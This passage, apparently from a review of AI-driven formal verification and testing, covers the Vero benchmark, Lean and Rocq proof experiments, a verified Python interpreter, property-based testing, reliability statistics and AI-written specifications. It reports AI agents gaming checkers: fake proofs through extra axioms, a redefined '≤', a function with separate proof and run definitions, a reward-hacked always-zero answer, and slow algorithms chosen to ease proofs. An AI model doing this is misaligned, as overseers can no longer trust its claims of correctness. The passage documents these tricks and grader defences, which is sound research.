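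Scores like these go out of date quickly, and these include no model released since the study. Even for the same model, scores changed during the study. In an early round, GPT-5.5 at its highest setting left 7 of the 79 specifications of one blockchain contract unproved, including the contract's main invariant, but in the final round it proved all 79.

### Why most specifications are not enough

GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the specifications in Vero's 43 repositories, which have 63 specifications on average. If it had that chance of proving each specification independently, we would expect it to finish fewer than one repository. It finished 27 because all 343 of its failures were in the other 16. Nine of those 16 had more than ten specifications left to prove, and only six had five or fewer left.

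The failures cluster because specifications in the same repository often depend on the same missing idea. PiggyBank, a small smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain), has 23 specifications. Every model, in both modes, proved the same 17 and failed the same 6. All 17 concern a single call to the contract. For example, one requires that an attempt to insert a negative amount fail, which an agent can prove by going through the possible cases. The other six concern every state that the blockchain can reach, or a whole history of transactions. One of them requires that the balance recorded by the contract match its balance on the blockchain whenever the contract has no payments waiting to go out. To prove this, the agent has to find an invariant that holds at the start and that every possible transaction preserves. None of the agents completed such a proof.

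An invariant often has to be stronger than the specification it supports. In the blockchain contract with 79 specifications, for example, one specification requires that adding a batch of deposits give the same result as adding them one by one. The natural proof, by induction from k deposits to k + 1, fails because the step depends on two facts that the specification doesn't state: that the contract is still in a valid state after k deposits, and that its settings have not changed. GPT-5.5 succeeded by proving a larger statement that combined five facts about the state after each deposit. Its proofs for this contract run to 6,052 lines and include 99 lemmas of its own.

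In the 82 runs that solved a repository, agents typically put more than 70% of their proof text into lemmas, and in 80 of those runs at least one lemma served several specifications. Ye and colleagues also measured how long a chain of lemmas each specification needed in one of GPT-5.5's successful proofs, then looked at the other runs' results on that specification. When agents wrote their own code, specifications that needed no lemma passed 84% of the time, compared with 51% for those that needed a chain of four or more.

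A score per specification therefore mostly measures how an agent does on the many easy ones. Combining all the runs does not help much, because no model succeeded on 219 of the specifications in either mode. All 219 are in ten repositories. In a library that constructs the real numbers, no agent proved any of the 82 specifications.

### Choosing code that is easier to prove

Agents that write their own code can choose a program whose correctness is easy to prove. One repository, munkres, finds the cheapest way to assign workers to jobs. The original uses the Hungarian algorithm, a fast but intricate method that takes 409 lines in Lean. When the agents had to verify this code, every model proved the same 12 of 19 specifications and failed the 7 about whether the result was the cheapest. When they could write their own code, GPT-5.5 at both settings and Claude Opus 4.8 all replaced the algorithm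 with a program that lists every possible assignment and picks the cheapest, and they proved all 19 specifications.

The new program meets its specification but is too slow for large problems. Twenty workers can take twenty jobs in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways, and a computer that checked a billion of them a second would need 77 years. In the repository for sorted lists, GPT-5.5 also replaced binary search with a scan from the beginning of the list. It had proved only 24 of 49 specifications for the supplied binary search, whose proof needs an invariant about the range between lo and hi, but it proved all 49 for the scan. On a list of a million numbers, a scan can make a million comparisons, compared with about 20 for a binary search.

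In de Moura's proposal, a slow program like this is only the specification for a fast one. These agents stopped at the slow program because nothing in the specification they were given ruled it out. Ye and colleagues point out that a specification could include running time, but this requires a formal model of how long each operation takes, and the original projects don't have one.

Agents succeeded slightly more often when given working code than when they wrote the code themselves. Across the 172 combinations of model and repository, agents solved 17 only with the supplied code and 13 only with their own. An unfinished function can stop the whole repository from compiling, and the score is then zero. Claude Opus 4.8 proved 116 of 127 specifications for a data-compression library when given the code, but scored zero when it wrote the code itself because it left three functions empty.

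Agents also tended to treat their code as finished once they had written it. In a repository for polynomial arithmetic, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote its own version of a function that removes leading zeros, and then needed to prove a lemma stating that its version always agreed with the one in the specifications. Attempts at this lemma appear in 16 of the scratch files it left behind. Copying the definition from the specifications would have made the lemma trivial.

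### Fake proofs and defences against them

An AI that searches for anything a checker will accept may find output that passes without proving that the code meets the intended specification. The crudest method is to weaken or delete the specification. Vero's grader prevents this by inserting only the text between certain markers, where the agent's code and proofs belong, into a fresh copy of the repository and discarding all other changes.

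An agent can also assume what it should prove. Lean provides a placeholder called "sorry" for missing proofs, and it lets users declare any statement as an axiom. The grader therefore has Lean list the assumptions behind each theorem, and accepts only the three standard axioms of Lean's logic. It rejected 368 results for using other assumptions. Most often the agent had relied on compiled code, the kind of shortcut behind Trail of Bits' false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In a library for Base58, a way of writing data with 58 characters, GPT-5.5 used this shortcut to check the table of characters, so the grader rejected its proofs for 28 of 53 specifications. The statement about the table was true, but its proof depended on trusting Lean's compiler.

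Other tricks change the meaning of a specification without changing its text. An agent could redefine "≤" for decimal numbers to be true of any two numbers, so that every list of them would count as sorted. Lean would report no unusual axiom. Vero's grader uses fixed rules to flag suspicious definitions and a language model to judge the doubtful ones, so this layer is less certain than the other two.

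The most effective trick appeared during the benchmark's development, in a library that finds shortest paths. Lean allows a function to have one definition for proofs and another for running. For proofs, the agent defined its function as the cost of a cheapest path, if there is one, which made the function correct by definition. For running, it attached an ordinary algorithm and proved nothing about it. The algorithm gave the same answers as the reference code on 20,440 generated graphs, so testing would not have exposed the substitution. A stricter specification would not have helped either, since the agent could again define the function as whatever the specification required. The grader now rejects any submission whose code uses this Lean feature.

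Other projects also follow the principle that the agent must not control the statement it proves. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against a specification approved beforehand.

### A library in which AI proved every lemma

Kan, Kan and Ertel achieved a far higher success rate than Vero in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (July 2026). They gave Claude Code, a general-purpose agent running Claude Opus 4.7, lemmas from existing Rocq projects. It proved all 318 lemmas in reglang, a library about regular languages, which are the text patterns that simple search expressions can describe. Earlier systems based on language models had proved barely one in eight of these. Claude Code also proved all 4,257 lemmas in the four core parts of Iris, a framework for reasoning about programs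 whose threads share memory, and 217 more that verify parts of Rust's standard library.

The agent received one lemma at a time and could use any approach to prove it. If Rocq rejected the proof, the agent got back the failing step, the error message and whatever remained to be proved, and could try again up to thirty times. Earlier systems had imposed a strategy, such as predicting one proof step at a time or splitting a goal into smaller goals, and typically proved between 12% and 48% of their targets. Kan and colleagues dropped the strategy and kept only the checks. Their software blocked Rocq's equivalent of "sorry", new axioms and new imports, made sure that the agent had not dropped or altered a lemma, and stopped proof steps that ran forever.

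Claude Opus 4.8, a later version of the same model, solved only 8 of Vero's repositories when it had to write the code. The gap comes largely from the difference between the tasks. In Iris and reglang, the definitions already existed, and people had already divided the whole argument into lemmas that were true, useful and in a workable order. When the agent reached a difficult lemma, the facts it needed were usually just above it in the file. Vero's agents had to invent the intermediate lemmas themselves, and most of the agents failed at that step.

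The scoring was also more forgiving. Each lemma was scored separately, and the agent had up to thirty attempts at each, whereas 90 minutes for 63 specifications leaves under a minute and a half for each. The original proofs of Iris and reglang are public, so the model may have seen them in training. As a partial check on this, the agent proved 72 Iris lemmas that nobody had yet translated into Lean. It could not have copied Lean proofs of these, though Rocq proofs existed.

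The study is still strong evidence about proof writing. Experts can spend hours or days on a single lemma in Iris, and its lemmas cover concurrency, which most benchmarks leave out. The study indicates that an AI can carry out almost any proof in a library whose plan people have already worked out, but it gives much less evidence about whether an AI can make the plan.

### A verified Python interpreter

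In Vero's solved repositories, the agent typically wrote fewer than a hundred lines of code. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), written with the company Theorem, describes a larger program. The report is mostly about no-crash proofs for 123 open-source libraries, but Claude also wrote an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, for a subset of Python. The interpreter is written in Rust, and the proof of its correctness uses Verus.

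Crichton (2026) explains in *Proof-Oriented Programming in Verus vs. Lean* that many verification tools can check only a model of a system. Verus checks a proof about the Rust code itself, so the main uncertainty is in the specification instead.

A Python interpreter is hard to specify because Python has no precise written definition, and its reference manual gives little detail on unusual cases. According to *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026), "Python" in practice means whatever CPython does. CPython is the program that runs almost all Python code. The specification for Claude's interpreter therefore formally describes CPython's behaviour on the chosen subset, as the Russian technology news site OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

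The proof covers whether the interpreter matches this description. CPython has no proof of its own, so whether the description matches CPython has to be tested. The developers ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated Python programs on both the new interpreter and CPython, and the results agreed in 99.95% of cases. OpenNET reports that the differences, in about 850 programs, were known edge cases. If the proof holds, the interpreter follows its specification on every program in the subset, so a disagreement usually means that the specification itself differs from CPython.

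The reassurance from the 99.95% figure depends on which programs the generator wrote. Some mistakes appear only when a program uses a rare combination of features, and random programs may never contain that combination. If the specification has such a mistake, the proof cannot catch it, because an interpreter with the same mistake would still satisfy the specification.

Andrews and Zhang got a specification from existing software more thoroughly, by having agents running Claude Opus 5.5 copy CPython's functions line by line into Lean. The agents tested each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it, and a separate agent then reviewed the work. By November the reviewing agents had accepted 4,071 functions, and the project covered about 16% of CPython. The project also produced 418 bug reports about CPython itself, about 55 of which describe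 ways for ordinary Python code to crash the interpreter or corrupt memory. A faithful copy of CPython includes such bugs, so an interpreter proved to match that copy would be free of bugs only in the sense that it behaves exactly like CPython.

### Mistakes in the given specifications

These experiments treat the specification as correct, but writing 2,705 correct specifications was difficult. Ye and colleagues let agents challenge specifications by proving that no program can meet one, that several contradict each other, or that the supplied code violates one. They found 38 faulty specifications this way in 9 of the 43 repositories, all of which people had already reviewed, and repaired them before the final evaluation.

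One of the contradictions was in a library for checking digital certificates. One specification required the program to accept "=", which marks padding at the end of encoded data. Another required it to reject all characters between "9" and "A" in the standard character table, which include "=". Some repairs were also wrong. In a library for sets of bits, a second AI agent found an error in the first correction to a group of four specifications.

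Agents discover mistakes like these because the mistakes make a proof impossible. A specification that is too weak makes the proof easier, so an agent has no reason to report it. One example was the sorting task that an empty list could satisfy. The assignment task that allows a 77-year search is, in a way, another. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot establish whether a specification is complete or means what its author intended, and they relied on people to check this.

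Success in such an experiment can therefore mean quite different things. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is very optimistic about formal verification, but is not confident in a system just because someone says they have formally verified it. Both the agents' program for assigning workers to jobs and the much more useful Python interpreter are formally verified.

Vero also includes almost no protocols in which several processes run at once, because their specifications were hard to translate into a Lean project of moderate size. It doesn't test maintenance, where an agent would have to change working code and repair its proofs. Most importantly, it doesn't test deciding what to prove. For each repository, people spent between several hours and a few days choosing the source, reviewing the translation and checking the specifications before any agent began its 90-minute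 run. Crichton divided the work similarly when building a small verified data structure, writing most of the specifications by hand and using AI heavily for the proofs. That specification was easy to state, since the structure only had to behave like an ordinary set of numbers.

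## Tests generated from a specification, and what passing them shows

People can also use a formal specification to generate tests automatically, without proving anything. Such tests take much less work than a proof, and they work on code that wasn't written to be proved correct. Even with a proof, people need tests to answer some questions, such as whether the specification of Claude's Python interpreter matched CPython.

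### Generating the tests

Property-based testing became popular through QuickCheck, a tool that Koen Claessen and John Hughes published in 2000 for the programming language Haskell. The user describes the allowed inputs and a property the program should satisfy. The tool then generates inputs, runs the program on them, and reports any that break the property. Most such tools then look for a smaller input that fails the same way, because it is easier to debug.

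A specification supplies both the allowed inputs and the property to test. For Hoare's division program, the precondition (x ≥ 0 and y > 0) determines which numbers a testing tool may generate, and the postcondition (x = y × q + r and 0 ≤ r < y) is the property the results must satisfy. Nobody has to work out the expected answers beforehand, such as 3 with remainder 2 for 17 divided by 5.

If a program keeps data between calls, a bug may appear only after a particular sequence of calls. To find such bugs, testers can write a model, which is a simplified version of the system. For a bank, the model might be a table of balances. A testing tool generates a random sequence, such as "create account 1, deposit 50, create account 1 again", applies it to both the bank software and the table, and compares the balances after each step. The tool can also generate sequences systematically, so that every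 possible change of state in the model occurs in at least one test. Tolmach and Klaus point out that a formal model can be used for testing before anyone has completed a proof about it.

Random inputs rarely reach code that runs only under unusual conditions. In this fragment, x and y are 32-bit integers:

```
z = 2 * x + 1
if z == y:
    if y > x + 1000:
        crash
```

Only about one random pair in four billion passes the first condition, 2x + 1 = y. Symbolic execution finds a suitable pair by algebra. It runs the program with x and y as unknowns and collects the conditions along a chosen path. The path to the crash requires 2x + 1 = y and y > x + 1000. Substituting the first into the second gives 2x + 1 > x + 1000, or x > 999. A solver can return x = 1000 and y = 2001, and running the program on these numbers confirms the crash. If the conditions had contradicted each other, no input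 could have taken that path.

The difficulty is the number of paths. Thirty independent "if" statements in a row produce 2³⁰ paths, more than a billion, and a loop adds another path for every possible number of passes. Some conditions, such as those involving cryptographic functions, are also too hard for any solver.

Fuzzing finds test inputs by trial and error instead of algebra. A typical modern fuzzer starts from a few sample files, changes some of their bytes at random and records which parts of the program each run reaches. It keeps any input that reaches new code and mutates that input further. Over millions of runs, the fuzzer can reach code deep in a program, although a single condition like z == y can hold it up for a long time.

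### Measuring the strength of the tests

A large test suite can still be weak. Mutation testing measures a suite's strength by making small changes to the program, one at a time, and running the tests on each altered version, called a mutant. The score is the share of mutants that fail at least one test.

Suppose a tool changes the line "while r >= y" in the division program to "while r > y". For 17 and 5, the changed program, called a mutant, gives the right answer. For 15 and 5 it stops too early, with quotient 2 and remainder 5, which violates r < y. The mutant goes wrong only when x is a multiple of y. If a tester picks x at random below a million and y at random from 1 to 1,000, this happens in about 0.75% of tests. Running a hundred tests, a common default, would expose the mutant about half the time, and running a thousand would expose it almost always.

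If the tester had left r < y out of the property, no number of tests would have exposed this mutant, because 15 = 5 × 2 + 5 is true. A surviving mutant can therefore be a sign of a weak specification as well as of too few tests. It can also be a false alarm, since some changes don't affect what a program does. A high score is evidence only about the kinds of mistake that the tool introduces, so tests on small arrays could catch every faulty mutant of binary search and still miss the overflow.

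### How to tell whether an output is right

The oracle problem is the difficulty of judging whether a program's output is correct. It hardly arises for crashes. In *No Room for Bugs*, Hellerstein (2026) separates universal properties, such as memory safety, which every program should have, from properties specific to one program, such as "every voter can only vote once". A fuzzer can look for violations of universal properties in any program without a description of what the program is for, but it can detect a second vote as a bug only if someone has specified the rule.

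Compiler testing is an example of testing without a specification. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) presented Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, whose correct output nobody knows in advance. An example in *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019) tests whether a signed byte holding 1 is greater than an unsigned byte holding 255. The result should be 0, for false, but some compilers produced code that gave 1. A compiler that misreads the byte 255 as −1 would make this mistake.

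Csmith's users compile each program it generates with several compilers and compare the results. If the results differ, at least one compiler is wrong. In three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 new bugs, and every compiler they tested both crashed and silently produced wrong code on valid programs. But comparison can't reveal a mistake that all the compilers share.

A programmer with only one implementation can write a second, slower one to test it against. matklad (2026), in *Finding Bugs*, recommends this for algorithms and tries random testing on a known bug in a Rust library for text patterns. The pattern ".abb|b" means either any character followed by "abb", or just "b". The first match in "zabb" should be the whole text, but the library returned "b". The random tests first found a different bug in that version, then this one. matklad calls the evidence weak because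 he knew what he was looking for, and says that programmers should treat any bug a fuzzer misses as a bug in the fuzzer too.

A formal specification solves the oracle problem more generally, because it determines, for every input it covers, whether an output is right. Checking an output can also be far easier than computing it. For example, it takes one multiplication to check the factors of a huge number, even if finding them took years.

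Tests generated from a specification work only if a computer can evaluate the specification in reasonable time. For example, to confirm directly that an assignment of workers to jobs is the cheapest, the computer would have to compare it with every other assignment. No finite test can refute "the arbiter eventually grants every request", since the grant might still come later. Mistakes in the specification also carry over to the tests.

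### How much a run of passed tests shows

Suppose a program fails on a fraction p of the inputs it receives in use, and testers draw n inputs independently from the same source. The chance that all n tests pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is small, this is close to e^(−pn), which is about 5% when pn = 3. So if p were larger than 3/n, the chance of all n tests passing would be less than 5%. When all n tests do pass, statisticians say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n.

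Three hundred passes put the failure rate below 1%. Putting it below one in a billion requires three billion passes. That many runs would take 50 minutes for a function that runs in a microsecond, provided the oracle is just as fast, and about 5,700 years for a program that takes a minute per run.

The calculation assumes that the oracle never misses a failure and that the inputs resemble real use. Fuzzing the Lean version of zlib produced no memory faults in the Lean code in 105 million runs, which would give a bound of about one in 35 million. But the fuzzer built its inputs from earlier ones, so they were neither independent nor typical of the files people compress. Similarly, testing Jon Bentley's binary search on three billion small arrays would have shown nothing about how it handles arrays of a billion elements.

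*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) applies similar reasoning to systems such as aircraft controls. A common requirement was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in 10¹⁰ hours. Testers would expect to wait 1.14 million years to see one failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies of the system running at once. To show with 95% confidence that the system meets the requirement, they would have to test for three times as long without a failure.

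One shortcut Butler and Finelli examined is to track how quickly a program's failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs, and to extrapolate. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure rate per input dropped from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If this trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

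The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and use the output that most versions agree on. This helps less than it would if the versions failed independently, because programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. If three versions each failed independently on one input in a million, two would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Testing for rare shared failures takes as long as testing the whole system. Several copies of one AI model would probably share even more mistakes than separate human teams do.

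Computing power has since weakened part of this argument. If a control program ran 100 times faster in simulation than in flight, 100,000 processors could complete the required 30 billion hours in about four months. However, the simulated flights would have to match real ones closely enough to include one-in-a-billion situations, and no feasible amount of flying could confirm that they did. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that people can justify scientifically "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most critical systems but also notes that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

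The argument does not show that proofs do better on the same measure. Butler and Finelli say that a choice between formal verification and voting for such systems must rest on extrapolation or non-experimental reasoning. A proof is non-experimental reasoning that can cover inputs no test would ever reach, but it gives no failure rate for its trusted base.

### Inputs that an attacker chooses

The bound of 3/n is an average over ordinary use, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who chooses inputs to cause a failure. A bad input's rarity offers no protection once somebody finds it. The bug in the Lean runtime affected only the last 24 of the 2⁶⁴ possible sizes. A tester who picked sizes at random would hit one about once in 770 quadrillion attempts, but an attacker could write such a size into a file. Good testers deliberately try extreme values for this reason. Other bad inputs are harder to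 guess, such as the 20-megabyte input that triggers one of the bugs from Anthropic's work on open-source libraries.

The number of random tests needed to find a bug grows in proportion to the bug's rarity. A bug that affects one input in a million takes about a million tests to find, and one that affects one in a billion takes about a billion. Theorem Labs, which worked with Anthropic on verification, says that with its "fractional proof decomposition" the work grows with the logarithm of the rarity instead, so the rarer bug would take only 50% more work to find. The method combines property-based testing with partial evaluation, which simplifies a program by computing in advance whatever depends only on known inputs. Theorem Labs demonstrates it on a bug that Anthropic had in a routine for picking the largest of a set of numbers, using tests generated from a high-level specification. It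 is not yet clear how many programs have a structure that the method can exploit.

### AI agents that write property-based tests

Programmers use property-based testing less than ordinary tests, partly because good properties are hard to think of. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, had an agent running Claude Opus 4.1 propose properties and test them. The agent read a module's code and documentation to find properties that the code appeared intended to satisfy. For instance, decoding an encoded value should give back the original. It then wrote and ran the tests. When a test failed, the agent considered whether the program or the test was at fault before it filed a report.

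Maaz and colleagues ran the agent on 933 modules from 100 Python packages, and it produced 984 bug reports. They had Claude score the reports, discarded the bottom fifth and examined a random 50 of the rest by hand. They judged 28 of these (56%) to be valid bugs, but only 16 (32%) to be both valid and worth reporting to the developers. Because the sample was small, the true share of valid reports could lie between 42% and 70%. A stricter scoring system picked out 21 reports, of which 18 were valid and 17 worth reporting.

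One of the genuine bugs was in NumPy, Python's main numerical library. Its function for drawing random numbers from the Wald distribution, which contains only non-negative numbers, sometimes returned negative ones because of rounding. In another package, a function that should have split a dictionary into pieces returned the first piece over and over. The developers accepted patches for both.

Many of the false reports come from the oracle problem: the agent inferred the specification from names and documentation, and sometimes inferred the wrong one. It reported that a function for the date of Easter returned days other than Sunday. The developers replied that this was intended, because the function can use the Julian calendar, though they agreed it was confusing. The agent also expected an object called LookupDict to behave like a Python dictionary, which its developer had never meant it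 to do. Even the human reviewers often disagreed at first about which reports were valid.

The run cost $5,474. Maaz and colleagues put the cost at $9.93 per valid bug by applying the 56% validity rate to all 984 reports, including the bottom fifth, which they had not sampled. If none of that fifth were valid, the cost would be about $12.40 per valid bug. Either figure is low compared with the cost of a programmer's time, but it leaves out the labour of separating valid reports from false ones.

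That work falls on the people who maintain the software. Keles (2026), in *Bug Finding Considered Harmful?*, describes filing more than 500 bug reports in a month while developing a testing tool, and wonders whether bugs that billions of people have never hit were important. Many of them probably don't matter for a program's ordinary reliability, but software with even one of them is not free of bugs.

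### Four ways to look for logic bugs

A logic bug breaks a rule specific to the program, often without a crash or any other visible sign. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), published in December, compares four ways of using an AI to find such bugs:

- In agentic code review, the model reads the code, looks for mistakes and tries out its suspicions.
- In an informal correctness proof, it argues in ordinary language that the code obeys a rule, with no proof checker. A step that fails may point to a bug.
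- In AI-assisted fuzzing, it helps to set up a fuzzer and writes checks for it.
- In AI-driven symbolic execution, it directs an engine that solves for inputs.

*Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an experiment on 21 bugs that developers had already fixed. Nine came from the database SQLite and the rest from three compression and image libraries. Claude Mythos 5 received the unrepaired code and could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run. A bug counted as found if the old and repaired versions gave different results on at least one of these inputs. Each method had three runs per bug. In the "blind" trials, the model had only the code, while in the "informed" trials it also received the invariant that the bug broke.

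| Method | Found blind | Found with the invariant |
|---|---|---|
| Code review | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Informal proof | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 of 21 | 13 of 21 |
| Fuzzing | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 |

The figure of 13 overstates how well symbolic execution worked, because the model found those bugs by reading the source code and the engine confirmed only two of them. Fuzzing did badly even with the right invariant, probably because random inputs seldom reached the faulty case. Projects like SQLite have also been fuzzed for years, so the remaining bugs were likely ones that fuzzers miss.

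The invariant more than doubled the number of bugs that informal proofs found, which supports the view that a specification is valuable even without a formal proof. But the researchers supplied exactly the rule that the code broke. A full specification of SQLite would contain many rules, and a reviewer would not know which one to suspect.

Newer models did better at blind code review. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* (Antipov, 2026) cautions that the set of bugs is small and that newer models remember some of them from training. Memory can't explain all the results, because the methods also found bugs that nobody had reported. Together, the models and methods found 316 more bugs in old versions of the four projects. Developers already knew of 189, and Anthropic is reporting the other 127.

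In a separate search, informal proofs exposed more than a hundred errors in the Linux kernel's eBPF verifier, which decides whether small programs are safe to run inside the kernel. One error, present since 2020, let a local user gain extra privileges. The verifier determined that a certain pointer could not be zero, but wrongly applied this to a comparison of only the last 32 bits, which can all be zero even when the full 64-bit pointer is not.

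### A compiler written to pass its tests

In these experiments AI tested existing software, but it can also write new software, using a large existing test suite in place of a specification. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler from scratch. They produced 100,000 lines of Rust over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, for just under $20,000. The compiler passed 99% of most compiler test suites and could build a working Linux kernel for three types of processor.

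Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests, because an agent that works alone will solve the wrong problem if the tests are wrong. The Linux kernel either worked or didn't, so all 16 agents kept running into the same bug. Carlini used GCC, an established compiler, as an oracle. A script compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with Claude's compiler and the rest with GCC. If the resulting kernel failed, the bug involved the files compiled with Claude's compiler, and the script could narrow them down by moving some over to GCC. This let each agent work on a different bug. Some bugs appeared only when two particular files were both compiled with Claude's compiler, so finding them required a further search for pairs.

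The compiler still had gaps. It relied on GCC for the 16-bit code that starts Linux on ordinary PCs, because its own version was over 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32. It couldn't build every project, and the programs it compiled ran more slowly than those GCC produced with all of GCC's optimisation turned off. Towards the end of development, new features and fixes often broke things that had worked. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, reports that Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler framework, was nonetheless generally impressed with the code.

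Tests with random programs exposed a weakness in Claude's compiler that the test suites had missed. Regehr (2026) discusses results posted by others, in which the compiler silently produced wrong code for 14 of 101 programs from the generator Csmith and 5 of 101 from a later generator, YARPGen. Regehr, who worked on both generators, considers the compiler more sophisticated than a student project but far below GCC or Clang.

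The compiler's 99% pass rate on the test suites and its 14% failure rate on Csmith's programs can both be correct. The agents had kept working until the compiler passed the suites, so the suites were no longer a sample of unseen programs, and the statistical bound no longer applied to them. Csmith's programs were unseen, but they are also stranger than the C that people write, so the failure rate on ordinary programs is probably much lower than 14%.

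Random test generators also stop finding bugs eventually. After Csmith had stopped finding bugs in the then-current versions of GCC and LLVM, other techniques found many more. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) conclude that a generator stops finding bugs because its biases keep it from exercising some parts of the compiler. They built YARPGen partly to learn what earlier methods had missed.

Andrews and Zhang's later project used CPython as an oracle in much the same way, but then went on to proofs, which the C compiler doesn't have.

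### When to rely on tests

An ordinary computer can test a function of one 32-bit number on all 4.3 billion possible inputs. If the test can tell exactly whether each output is correct, the result is conclusive for the machine that ran it. For larger programs, tests may be enough if an occasional failure is tolerable, nobody is attacking the software and the tests resemble its actual use. An internal reporting tool might meet these conditions, but a web browser does not.

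Tests are useful even when the goal is a proof. A few seconds of random testing may show that a proposed theorem is false and save an agent hours of trying to prove it. After the proof is finished, tests can be used to check the trusted base, as fuzzing was with the Lean runtime.

Tests are most misleading when the program's author could see them. Carlini warns that with autonomous agents "it is easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done". AI-written patches have passed a project's tests and later turned out to be wrong. One remedy is to generate new tests from the specification after the agent has finished and never show the agent the results. If the agent sees the failures and repairs the code, the next assessment needs a new set of tests.

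## Experiments in which AI writes the specification

Most of the experiments with proofs started from a specification that people supplied. In Vero, for instance, people reviewed every specification before the final runs. For ordinary software, an AI would first have to write the specification from informal text. If that specification is wrong, the AI can still produce a valid proof, but the proof is useless.

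*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a model that earned a reward whenever a verifier accepted its program. In one task, a puzzle called Cowbell Packing, the postcondition required only that the answer not be negative. A program that always returns 0 satisfies this, so the model could earn the full reward without solving the puzzle.

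### How a specification can be wrong

Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, use a small search task to illustrate the possible mistakes. Given a sorted list, the program must return the first position of a number k, counting from 0, or −1 if k is absent. A specification of this task can fail in several ways:

- It can be too weak and accept wrong outputs. Suppose it requires only that k stand at the returned position. For the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 and k = 20, it accepts position 3, although the first 20 is at position 1.
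- It can be too strong and reject correct outputs. If it always requires a position in the list, no program can meet it when k is absent.
- It can exclude legitimate inputs. A precondition that every number be larger than the one before rules out the list above.
- It can cover only part of the task. If the user also wanted a function that deletes the first k, a perfect specification of the search leaves the deletion unchecked.

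As in Vero, failed proofs tend to reveal a specification that is too strong, but a proof can succeed despite the other mistakes. For example, under the precondition that excludes repeated numbers, a program that returns any position of k is provably correct, because k can occur only once. On real lists, which may contain repeats, the program will sometimes return the wrong position.

Training can encourage such mistakes if it rewards specifications that verify. *SpecRL* (2026), a training method for writing specifications, gives no reward for the postcondition "true", which every output satisfies, or the precondition "false", which allows no inputs. Without this rule, a trivial specification that verifies could score higher than a serious attempt that doesn't.

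### Specifications for programming puzzles

Agarwal and colleagues had six models write specifications in the language of Verus for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. Contestants there can submit "hacks", inputs designed to break one another's programs. The researchers used these hacks to get invalid inputs, which a precondition should reject, and wrong outputs from real programs, which a postcondition should reject. They compiled each specification into a program that accepts or rejects a given case, then ran it on an average of about 230 cases per problem. A specification passed only if it correctly accepted or rejected every case.

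Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote specifications that passed for 77.8% of the problems, compared with 57.8% for GPT-5.3 Codex and 51.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Three open-weight models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%, partly because many of their specifications did not compile. GPT-5.3 Codex would have scored 76.6% if the tests had not included invalid inputs and wrong outputs, so nearly a fifth of its specifications accepted every valid case but also accepted at least one invalid input or wrong output.

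The models could often solve problems that they had specified wrongly. Agarwal and colleagues took 187 problems for which GPT-5.3 Codex had written a wrong specification and asked it to solve each with an ordinary Python program. It solved 153. On those 153, a proof would have checked correct code against a wrong specification.

Scores are much lower in *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, which used 164 short programming exercises. Models had to write each specification in Rocq from a description and a working program. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a model from late 2025, scored best with 28.05%, and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored worst with 1.22%. To pass, a specification had to accept every correct output tested, an average of about 756 per exercise, and a language model had to prove each acceptance in Rocq. The specification also had to reject ten wrong outputs from altered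 copies of the working program.

These scores partly measure the ability to write proofs. Experts wrote specifications for all 164 exercises, but the best model at this kind of proof could confirm all the correct outputs for only 50 of them (30.49%). Gemini's 46 successes are close to that, so the study doesn't show that its specifications were much worse than the experts'. The researchers treat a missing proof as inconclusive.

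Acceptance by a verifier is also a poor measure of quality. In *VerusEval* (2026), only 42.3% of the AI-written Verus files that the verifier accepted passed all three checks on the meaning of the specification, and 53.5% were flagged by at least one check. Setups with higher acceptance rates did not consistently produce more correct specifications.

### SWE-Proof and real software issues

Bug reports are often vaguer than the careful descriptions that come with contest problems, and the repair has to fit into a large existing program. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, September 2026) studied this harder case using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from 12 open-source Python projects. Each issue comes with the developers' repair and a set of hidden tests. The median repair adds four lines and removes two.

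Ma and colleagues first had AI agents write a specification, a verified repair and a proof for every issue. The agents could see the developers' repair and the hidden tests. They did this separately for three verification tools: Nagini, which checks annotated Python; Velvet, a small programming language inside Lean; and Lean itself. Each specification had to reject the original faulty code.

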